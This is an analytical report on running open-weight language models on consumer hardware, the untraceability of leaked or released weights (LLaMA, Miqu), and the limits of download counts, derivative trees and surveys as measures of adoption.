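*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much ordinary use could move to private machines, which tests built from hard problems do not show. The study used about a million queries: 500,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 exam questions. It ran more than 20 local models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on eight kinds of hardware, from an Apple M4 Max to data-centre chips. A reasoning or exam answer counted as adequate if it was correct, and a chat reply if GPT-4o judged it at least as good as the reply from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

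The best single model in the study, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% of the queries adequately. The best local model from 2023 answered 23.2% adequately, and the best from 2024 answered 48.7%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

The study's headline figure of 88.7% is higher because it is based on sending every query to whichever of the 20-odd models will answer it best. This method is generous because, with so many models, one may be right by chance. On MMLU-Pro, which supplied a small part of the queries and offers ten options per question, 20 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 88% of the time. Someone using a single model should expect at most the 71.3% that gpt-oss-120b achieved, and less on a modest laptop, because that model takes up 63 GB. Among smaller models, Qwen3-14B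 answered 60.0% of queries adequately, Qwen3-8B 57.5% and Qwen3-4B 49.6%.

Local models were much better at chat than at reasoning. The best one handled 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. Even with the best local model for each query, coverage was about 60% in architecture and engineering, compared with over 93% in creative fields and the humanities. The main results cover single questions rather than conversations, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed non-English chat prompts. They used models from October 2025 or earlier, so the best local models of late 2026 would probably do better.

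### What laptops, desktops and gaming cards can hold

Laptops can now run much stronger models than two years ago, mainly because the models have improved. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks the best open model that fits on Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro and produces at least five tokens a second. The laptop's maximum memory was 128 GB in both May 2024 and May 2026, while the best model's score on one version of the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. By the article's calculation, the score doubled every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 20. The scores are for full-precision models, and a 4-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower, by the article's estimate.

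These MacBooks and some small desktops, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, have unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics chip share, so a model can use most of it. A gaming card has its own memory, which is usually faster but smaller. The table's sizes for K2 Horizon and GLM-5.2 are calculated from their parameter counts.

| Machine | Memory | A model that fits | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
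| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | K2 Horizon 7B at 4.89 bits per weight | 4.3 GB |
| Gaming card | 24 or 32 GB | Qwen3.8 27B at Q4_K_M | 17 GB |
| Top MacBook Pro | 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash (284 billion parameters), mostly at about 2 bits | 80.8 GB |
| Large server | Over 424 GB | GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) at 4.5 bits | 424 GB |

Models for ordinary laptops have also improved. In April, Gemma 4 31B was one of the two leading models of its size. Seven months later, K2 Horizon 7B, a model less than a quarter as large, had a higher score. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses another scale, the Progress Index, gives K2 Horizon 263 and Gemma 254.

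A model that fits on a consumer machine may still be slow. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran the model's 17 GB version on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB and on a DGX Spark. The model answered a question about a large program by reading its files, then wrote and tested a working script. But it produced only 15 to 30 tokens a second, compared with 184 for the hosted GPT-5.6 Luna. It took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle at its default setting and just over two minutes with reasoning switched off, though the faster drawing was worse.

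The difference in speed matters more on long tasks. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B takes an average of 28.8 minutes per task when a hosting company runs it at 64 tokens a second. At the speeds Willison measured, writing the same number of tokens would take one to two hours.

The 2026 memory shortage makes new machines more expensive, so some buyers will settle for less memory and smaller models. Computers that people already own are unaffected and can run better models each year. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small programming tasks, on either an RTX 5090 or an M2 Ultra, an Apple chip from 2023. He described the work as "nothing really impressive, but definitely a helpful tool for a maintainer".

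### Which capabilities are beyond a host's view

Good consumer machines can now run models that handle conversation, summaries, drafting, image description and short programming jobs. Low speed matters little for work that can run unattended. At 15 to 30 tokens a second, one laptop could generate a thousand fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each in about three to six hours, and no hosting company would see the requests.

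Small models can also have abilities that nobody has tested them for. In November, researchers reported that leading models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, could interpret the raw weights of another model. A day later, Willison found that Qwen3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could do this for at least one of the researchers' examples.

The strongest open models still need servers, and the best evidence of serious hacking ability concerns these larger models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026. GLM-5.3 could also turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks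 before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.2, so most people who want a model this capable have to go through a hosting company or a cloud provider, which might notice what they do. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with the model would cost only about $46 at the developer's prices.

That chance may not last long for any given level of ability. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that Qwen3.6-27B had outscored an open model it released in February on all major coding tests. The older model's files take up 807 GB, while *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) describes running the new one from a 16.8 GB file. The test results are the developer's own and cover only coding. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8 27B was already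 within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August, but the index does not test hacking, and AISI's published comparison did not include an open model that small. If hacking ability follows coding ability onto consumer machines, hosts and cloud providers will have only a year or two to watch for a new capability before people can use it without them.

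## Why released weights cannot be followed from copy to copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot find out how many copies exist or who holds them all. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Copying the weights leaves no record with the developer.
2. Running a copy requires contact with nobody.
3. Ordinary machines are enough to run many models.
4. Converting the weights changes the file, so a search for exact matches misses converted copies.
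5. Removing one source leaves the other copies.

The first premise alone makes any register of copies incomplete. The other four rule out the obvious ways to make up for the gaps. A developer could find unrecorded copies if each one had to contact a server before running, if only a few large machines could run the model, or if all copies were identical files. The gaps would also matter less if deleting the original deleted all the copies.

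Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for harm. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer cannot close a model once it is open. Still, each premise has exceptions that let developers and researchers learn something about where copies go.

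### How LLaMA spread

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that researchers had to apply for the weights and that Meta approved applications case by case. At that point, Meta could list everyone it had sent the model to, which is about as close as a developer can get to a register of copies.

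On Friday, 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so no single server distributes it.

An independent researcher who goes by shawwn described what happened next to The Verge. While the torrent was still downloading, shawwn looked through the files that had arrived and found a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. The link fetched the weights from Meta's own servers at 220 MB a second, and shawwn shared it online. Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy on Cloudflare, a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads, and had changed a download script to fetch the weights from there. The announcement received more than 140,000 views. shawwn could only assume that thousands of people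 had downloaded the model.

Meta could probably identify the leaker. An outsider, shawwn, made the reasonable guess that the company had generated a separate link for each approved applicant and only needed to compare the link in the torrent with its list. Meta's servers may also have logged the internet addresses of people who used the link before it stopped working. Meta would have had no such record of people who downloaded the weights through the torrent or from Cloudflare, because those downloads did not go through its servers.

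Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak. Meta began to file takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a website for sharing code, to remove shawwn's repository. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them forks (other users' copies of the original). But the repository held the download script rather than the weights, so removing it made the model harder to find without deleting anyone's copy of the weights. The number of repositories is also a poor guide to how many people had the model, because someone could copy the script without running it, or get the weights by torrent without visiting GitHub.

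Takedown requests work best on people already inclined to follow the rules. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Stanford researchers, who had trained a model called Alpaca from LLaMA, were withholding its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The article called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright.

In June, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the model's "distribution, repurposing, and end use", including in fraud aimed at users of its own platforms. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta could have answered the first question from its records. To answer the second, it could search public websites for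 re-uploads and look for fraud on Facebook, but it could not count copies on private disks.

### What a gated download records

Meta kept an approval step for LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. People must share their contact information with Meta before they can download the model from its official Hugging Face page. This is the best objection to the first premise, because Meta then has a record of who downloaded the first copies and can write to them if it discovers a flaw.

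However, the record covers only the first recipient. Mirage Studio, the maker of a private alternative to ChatGPT, published converted weights as *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, with a note that anyone who had been denied access to the official repository could download "the exact same model" there. The record may also include people who gave a false name, never downloaded the weights or deleted them a week later.

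Torrents also leave some traces, because participants can see one another's internet addresses. An observer who joined the LLaMA torrent could have listed the addresses connected at the time. But an address may belong to a household, an office or a service that hides its customers' own addresses, and the list would not include anyone who got the files another way, such as on a memory stick.

### Running a copy without contacting anyone

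Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp one week after the LLaMA leak. Its main goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantisation, as Willison reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. On 11 March, Willison (2023) described running the smallest LLaMA on his laptop from a 4 GB file in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*. MakeUseOf reports that the program runs locally and sends no data to Meta.

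Other applications do send telemetry, so the second premise is not true of every user. But telemetry goes to the application's maker, which usually isn't the model's developer. The phone manufacturer in the earlier example knows so much because it supplies the phone, the software and the model. Someone who downloads weights can usually choose a program that sends no telemetry or keep the computer offline, so a count based on telemetry will tend to miss the people who most want to avoid being counted.

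The third premise has a more important exception. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power and technical skill that Tse and colleagues consider the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Many people who want to run such a model will have to rent machines from a cloud provider, which will have a record of them.

Quantisation narrows this exception. In March 2023, shawwn expected people to run the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a data-centre chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 37 GB, which fits in the memory of Willison's MacBook. Mistral Large 4 is far too large for that laptop. Watching large servers could therefore reveal copies of the biggest models, but not of those that people can run at home.

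### Why a hash finds only identical files

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from all the bytes in a file. Identical files have the same hash, whatever their names, so an investigator can search for copies of a known file by comparing hashes instead of whole files.

The four weights from the earlier rounding example show why this fails after quantisation. Suppose a very simple hash multiplies the first number in a file by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, then adds the results. Written in hundredths, the original weights are 12, −35, 7 and 28:

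12 − 70 + 21 + 112 = 75

An exact copy also gives 75, even if somebody renames it. The quantised version stores 2, −7, 1 and 6 instead:

2 − 14 + 3 + 24 = 15

Somebody who searches for 75 will miss the quantised file, and nobody can tell from the number 15 that the two files are related. With real hashes, it is far harder to make two different files produce the same result. SHA-256, which Hugging Face displays for large files, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. For practical purposes, a match proves that two files are identical, but a mismatch shows only that they differ somewhere, not whether they contain the same model.

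Five files of Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face illustrate this. Two contain Meta's original weights, one in *Add 7B models* and the other posted by zhanjun in *7b / consolidated.00.pth*. TheBloke published a quantised version in *Llama-2-7B-GGUF / llama-2-7b.Q4_K_M.gguf*, and jackos shared the same file under a slightly different name in *llama-2 / llama-2-7b-q4_k_m.gguf*. The user dpant uploaded a separate conversion at the same quantisation setting in *Llama-2-7b-hf-Q4_K_M-GGUF*.

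| File | Source | Size | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | *Add 7B models* | 13.5 GB | d67a9180 |
| Original weights, another repository | zhanjun | 13.5 GB | d67a9180 |
| Q4_K_M version | TheBloke | 4.08 GB | 4567208c |
| The same Q4_K_M file, renamed | jackos | 4.08 GB | 4567208c |
| Separate Q4_K_M conversion | dpant | 4.08 GB | 0e14ed3b |

A search for the original's hash finds the first two files and misses the other three. If the search also includes the hash of TheBloke's version, it finds the renamed copy too, but it still misses dpant's file, even though that file has the same model, setting and listed size. The mismatch might come from different versions of the conversion program, or just from different descriptive text inside the file.

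Changes to descriptive text are the easier problem to solve. Gerganov's *gguf-hash* describes a llama.cpp tool that hashes only the weights, both as a whole and in separate blocks called tensors. Editing the model's description does not change these hashes, and if a few of the weights change, the hashes show which tensors differ. Quantising the model differently still changes the hashes.

A list of hashes can be more useful than the fourth premise suggests, because most people probably download a quantised file instead of making one. A company could search its computers for the hashes of a few hundred popular files and find many of the models its staff had installed. The search would miss a model that an employee had converted, so it works better for taking an inventory than for catching someone who is hiding a model. Tests of a model's weight values or behaviour can recognise some converted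 copies.

### The Miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users.

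A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was the company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model.

Mensch did not explain what the watermark was or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. In general, a developer that marks each customer's copy differently can tell whose copy leaked. Mistral had an easier task than a developer that publishes its weights, because it had started with only "a few selected customers". If everyone downloads the same file, any mark in it can identify the model but not the person who passed it on. A developer could mark each gated download separately, but the mark would still identify only the first recipient.

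Mistral could not establish who had downloaded the leaked model or what they did with it. By the time VentureBeat reported Mensch's confirmation, another user had published an unquantised version. That user presumably converted the leaked weights to a higher-precision format, since only the quantised files had leaked. Such a conversion produces new files with new hashes and makes the model easier to train further, though it does not restore the precision lost in rounding. A report on Hugging Face titled *Ethical issue(s)* called for the leaked model's removal. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand a takedown. Removing the leaked model would still have left the unquantised version online.

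Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2. Meta may have had a record of someone at Mistral downloading Llama 2, but that record would not have shown that Mistral had built this derivative, which customers had received it, or that a customer's employee would post it online.

### What happens when a source disappears

The LLaMA and Miqu cases each concern a single release. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines redistribution on a larger scale by counting models that people have altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. These models are a useful test of the fifth premise because a website has an obvious reason to remove them.

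The study covered Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Keyword searches, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and a crawl of everything from 15 prolific uploaders produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted these, leaving 12,360 relevant repositories. Of these, 3,471 were original releases of models altered to remove refusals, and 8,164 were copies repackaged to load in other software, with no further removal of refusals. The rest were merged models and training datasets.

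Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, but the number varied widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 repackaged copies of one account's 192 originals, an average of more than nine per original. The remaining originals averaged just under two.

The copies are spread across accounts, file formats and websites. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrated or recommended such models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. An application that got its copy from the Ollama library could keep working even if Hugging Face removed the original model.

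Repackaging is much more concentrated than the production of original altered models. At least 1,055 accounts had published original altered models, and 61% of them had published only one. Three accounts had published 52% of the repackaged copies, and the largest alone had published 36%. One of the other two describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, so the three accounts may represent only two independent groups. Hugging Face could therefore affect far more copies by acting against a few repackagers than by acting against the same number of original producers.

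This is a good reason to think that takedowns can slow the supply of new, convenient copies, but it is less clear that they can remove a model that has already spread. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, which included 936 repackaged copies. 10a Labs says these persist as downstream copies elsewhere but gives no follow-up count, so the share that people can still download is unknown. The removal could not delete files from users' disks, and anyone who still had an original could quantise it again.

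The study counts repositories rather than users or distinct sets of weights. A repository may have a million downloads or none, and a person who downloads a model once can copy it to ten machines. GPT-5 classified each candidate in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgements, so some of the 8,164 copies may be in the wrong category. The study also left out private repositories, direct downloads and other model hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. It is good evidence that many people redistribute altered models, but it does not measure how many people run them.

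### Why heavy use is easier to find than copies

Another objection is that a complete list of copies may be unnecessary. Many copies sit idle, and the heaviest users of a model are likely to need servers. A laptop running nonstop at 20 tokens a second generates about 1.7 million tokens a day. A business that needs a billion tokens a day would need almost 580 such laptops, so it will normally use data-centre chips or pay a hosting company. A few hosting companies could therefore see a large share of an open model's total use while holding only a tiny share of its copies.

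This helps with questions about a model's popularity or economic effect, but much less with questions about crime, because a small amount of text can do a lot of harm. A laptop can write a thousand fraudulent emails in an afternoon, which would be less than a thousandth of that business's daily output. Each hosting company also holds only its own records, and a developer has no automatic right to see them.

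Any list of copies can therefore give only a minimum. If Meta has a thousand names on its download list and finds another hundred copies on public websites, any number of other copies could still exist. Researchers can try to estimate the total from samples or surveys, and a rough estimate is enough for many purposes. But to recall a dangerous model, the developer would have to reach every holder. It can warn the people on its list and ask hosting companies to stop running the model, but it cannot confirm that nobody still has a copy.

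## Counting downloads and modified versions

A website that distributes models cannot track a copy of a model after someone downloads it, but it can count how often people and programs request one. These counts are the main public evidence of which open-weight models people adopt, but they don't measure how many copies or users a model has.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face usually consists of several files, so counting every file request would count one person many times. The site therefore counts only requests for certain "query files", as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains. The default is config.json, a small settings file, or one of three similar files. Software libraries can register a different file for the models they load.

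Hugging Face can count a download even when no weights are fetched. It counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without its contents. A program that only checks whether its copy of config.json is up to date can therefore add a download. Fetching the weights without requesting the query file adds nothing to the count, and an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* lists this among the common causes of a zero count.

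Hugging Face has a separate rule for GGUF files and counts every file downloaded. A repository may offer the same model at a dozen bit widths, so someone who clones the whole repository adds twelve downloads instead of one. Hugging Face expects most people to download a single file.

Hugging Face counts everything that one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its page on models describes no such window. The public totals for models can also fall, as users noticed in 2026 in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. One commenter recommended treating a fall as a revision of the counter, since outsiders could not tell whether it was a correction or a bug.

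### How Ollama counts a pull

Ollama's library shows one total of downloads, which it calls pulls, for each model family. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 had 114.1 million pulls across three sizes and 93 tags, which are labelled versions of the model. The total does not separate pulls of the 8-billion-parameter version, which fits on a laptop, from pulls of the 405-billion-parameter version, which is too large for one.

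Neither Ollama's FAQ nor its documentation of the pull command explains what counts as a pull in this total. According to Ollama's README, the same command also updates installed models, fetching only the parts that changed. If these updates count, one person with one copy could add several pulls.

The totals are also oddly similar for dozens of older, little-known models, which had between 0.8 and 1.1 million pulls each. Four of them (neural-chat, llama2-chinese, stable-code and nous-hermes2) had between 989,000 and 999,000. Demand for unrelated models is unlikely to be so even. Programs that pull the entire library, perhaps for backups or tests, would produce this pattern, though Ollama has not confirmed that explanation. If it is right, automatic pulls could make up most of an obscure model's total but would be a tiny share of Llama 3.1's.

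Ollama publishes only the total number of pulls for each model, but it has more detailed data. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists internet addresses, general location and "model download metadata" among the information it collects, but not the prompts people enter into local models. The company could probably use this data to estimate which countries a model's pulls came from.

### How 1,000 downloads can mean one machine

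Suppose a software company tests its product 40 times a day. Each test starts on a clean virtual machine, downloads a small model from Hugging Face, runs one prompt and deletes everything. After 25 days, the model's public download count has risen by 1,000, although the company never held more than one copy at a time and has none left.

Now suppose a bank downloads one GGUF file, checks it and copies it over an internal network to 1,000 laptops that have no internet access. The download counter rises by one. Ranking the two models by downloads would put the first far ahead, even though the bank's model is on 1,000 more machines.

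Counting each user at most once a day helps with the first case but not with the second:

| What happened | Public count | At most one per user per day | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 automated tests a day for 25 days | 1,000 | 25, if all tests count as one user | None |
| One download, copied to 1,000 offline laptops | 1 | 1 | At least 1,000 |
| One person clones a repository of 12 GGUF files | 12 | 1 | 12 files on one machine |
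| A program fetches the weights but not the query file | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Download counts overstate use in some cases and understate it in others. *The ATOM Report* warns that automated test systems inflate the totals, particularly for small models, and that a large deployment can count as a single download. Cloud companies may also keep their own copy of a popular model and serve it to customers without downloading it again from Hugging Face. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, with 3 million monthly downloads, could therefore have far fewer users than that, or more.

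### Five years of Hugging Face downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of these records. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, so they could use internal logs instead of the public counters. The data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted one download per user per day. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which excluded more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

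Trained annotators then examined by hand the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the total was 2,875 models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

Even after removing repeated downloads within a day, the researchers found suspiciously high download counts for old models. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models on servers, download the small model OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses. For many results, the researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the automated traffic, but also downloads by people who still choose older models. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The broad trend in concentration remained, though old models counted for far more when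 there was no limit.

In the hand-checked group, quantised models accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The group includes image, speech and text-classification models, so the share among chatbots may be quite different. The figures also do not count models that people quantise themselves after downloading the original weights.

Much of the growth went through intermediaries, which convert other developers' models to run in particular programs. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team combined. A developer who checks only the counter on its own page will miss these downloads.

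### Why the average model grew while small ones spread

The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median (the middle value when downloads are ordered by size) rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The rise in the mean is therefore compatible with the spread of quantised models for laptops.

A few giant models are enough to produce this difference. Suppose 97 of 100 downloads are of models with 0.4 billion parameters and three are of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion:

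mean = (97 × 0.4 + 3 × 671) ÷ 100 ≈ 20.5 billion parameters

The median is still 0.4 billion. The example is close to what happened, since DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 2.8% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

Quantisation can also directly raise the average parameter count of downloaded models, because it lets people use larger models without buying more memory. A machine with room for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can hold a 27-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M.

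Many of the model sizes are estimates. Hugging Face listed a parameter count for only 23.6% of the models, and Longpre and colleagues inferred most of the rest from file sizes. Quantisation shrinks the files, so this method may underestimate the parameter counts of some quantised models.

The median is also a poor guide to chatbots, because many downloads are of small models that classify text or help search it. *The ATOM Report* covers only about 1,500 prominent language models. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made up 33.8% of their downloads, and models below 10 billion made up about three-quarters. Most language model downloads are therefore of models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop after quantisation.

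Raw totals therefore favour small models. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) corrects for this by dividing a model's downloads by the median for the ten most downloaded models of its size. On this measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached roughly 17 to 20, while DeepSeek V3.2 was below 1. The correction makes popular large models easier to spot, but it does not measure how many people use them.

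### Family trees from declared parents

People who upload a modified version of a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from in a tag called base_model. A program can follow these tags to build a family tree of models and add up the downloads on each branch.

Suppose a developer's original model has 100 downloads. A law firm trains it further on contracts and publishes the result, which gets 300 downloads. A hobbyist then publishes a quantised version of the firm's model, which gets 600. The original's page shows 100 downloads, but its family has 1,000. If the law firm leaves out the tag identifying the original, the family's count falls to 100 and the other 900 downloads are counted under the firm's model. The hobbyist's downloads are lost from the original's count too, because the hobbyist's tag correctly identifies the firm's model, which no longer links to the original.

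Longpre and colleagues credit downloads in this way for some of their results. When a model has several parents, as a merged model does, they give all the credit to the parent listed first. In the group they checked by hand, 7% of downloads were of models at least two steps away from an original.

Unlike download counts, family trees show which models people build on. According to *The ATOM Report*, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. These figures exclude copies repackaged as GGUF or for Apple computers. That makes sense for measuring development, but anyone studying private use would want to include those copies. 10a Labs counted them separately for altered models.

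A family tree of models built from uploaders' tags can be incomplete or wrong. Uploaders may forget to tag the parent model, or hide it because its licence forbids what they did. They may also name a famous parent to attract attention, in which case a heritage test of the weights or behaviour is more reliable than the tag. *The ATOM Report* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still caused most of a spike in June 2024. Deleted models are missing from later snapshots, and a company that adapts a model for its own staff may never upload it.

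#### An attempt to forecast the number of derivatives

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how many fine-tuned derivatives (versions with further training) a model will have. They borrowed a formula for the way scientific papers gather citations:

derivatives after t months = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fitness λ sets the eventual total, which is e^λ − 1. μ determines how soon interest takes off, and σ determines how long it lasts. With λ = 7, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, a model would have about 23 derivatives after seven months, 342 after a year and 1,096 eventually.

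The researchers reported that most models fitted well, but the fit failed for 10 of the 50 models with the most derivatives, including both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All ten had come out in the second half of 2024, so the method had little history to work with. Recent models are the ones for which a forecast would be useful. Some of the successful fits also predict implausible totals. The fitted λ for Qwen1.5-0.5B is 21.2, which means about 1.7 billion derivatives in the long run, when all of Hugging Face has a few million models.

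They also applied the curve to downloads. From 20 days of data, they expected DeepSeek-R1 to pass 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its January 2025 release. *The ATOM Report* puts total downloads of all the Chinese models it tracks at 1.15 billion as of March 2026.

The same study also found, perhaps more usefully, that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the derivatives, and 249 of about 714,000 models accounted for 80% of the downloads. Someone who wants to recognise the models in common use can therefore start with a few hundred.

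### Country charts show makers, not users

Interconnects, which publishes *The ATOM Report*, now updates the report's main figures daily. Its *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a free dashboard of downloads and derivatives by geography and organisation, which Interconnects launched to show the gap between the US and China. According to the ATOM figures behind the dashboard, Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models.

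In these charts, a model's country is where its developer has its headquarters, so a download of Qwen in Ohio counts toward China's total. A reader of Interconnects asked how many Americans were downloading Chinese models and was told that Hugging Face does not offer download data by region.

The counting rule also changes the size of China's lead over the US. Longpre and colleagues gave China 17.1% of downloads and the US 15.8%, with most of the rest going to individual users and international online groups. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported shares of 44.2% and 27.9% from the same project. Its total for China alone is 2.7 billion downloads, more than Longpre and colleagues' entire deduplicated dataset, so its figures probably come from the public counters.

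### Hosted tokens, user figures and forum posts

Token counts come closer than download counts to measuring use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, counts the tokens each model processes. *The ATOM Report* used OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

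Meta's share in the OpenRouter token data fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, but only because no Meta model was still in the top ten. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026 and still attracted about a tenth of new derivatives. Perhaps people run Llama mostly on their own machines, or old test systems keep downloading it. The token data exclude private use, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Longpre and colleagues add that OpenRouter has a limited range of users and favours models that have no service of their own elsewhere.

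*The ATOM Report* replies that all the available measures of usage correlate strongly with downloads. That is a fair defence of its broad conclusion about China and the US. It is a weaker defence of conclusions about single developers, as Meta's case suggests, and it doesn't cover private use, because there is no independent measure of private use to compare with downloads.

Morgan (2026), Ollama's chief executive, says in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* that about 10 million developers use Ollama every month and that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have it on desktops. He does not explain how the company got these figures. A company may count toward the 85% if it has Ollama on just one desktop. Ollama also offers cloud models, so not every monthly user runs a model locally.

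A survey of randomly chosen people could reach private users without inspecting their computers. If 30 of 1,000 adults said they had run a model at home in the past month, the estimate would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point. In a country of 50 million adults, that would be between 1 and 2 million people. This margin accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong answers. Some people do not know whether their chatbot runs locally, and those with something to hide are unlikely to admit to running a model.

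The best evidence on why people run models at home comes from a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about doing so. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, and report closely reading 134 posts and 2,270 comments from heavily discussed threads on the relevant topics. Members valued privacy, reliability, the chance to experiment and freedom from a provider's restrictions on content. Difficult software put people off, as did the better performance of closed models, for example in languages other than English.

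These are the views of enthusiasts who like to write about their hobby, and choosing the busiest threads favours topics people argue about. The study therefore explains why some people run models privately, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

### Which of the four questions each measure answers

| Measure | Which model? | Where does it run? | Who runs it? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
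| Hugging Face downloads | Yes, under the uploader's name for it | No | No | No |
| Ollama pulls | The family, but not the size | No, though Ollama may know where pulls came from | No | No |
| Declared family trees | The ancestors, if the tags are right | No | Only accounts that publish derivatives | Sometimes, from a derivative's description |
| Dashboards by country | Yes, and who made it | No, only the maker's headquarters | No | No |
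| Hosted token shares | The ten busiest | On hosting companies' servers | No | No |
| Random surveys | If respondents know | Roughly, by region | Kinds of people, not names | Yes, if they answer honestly |
| r/LocalLLaMA posts | Those that members mention | Rarely | Only pseudonyms | Yes, for those who post |

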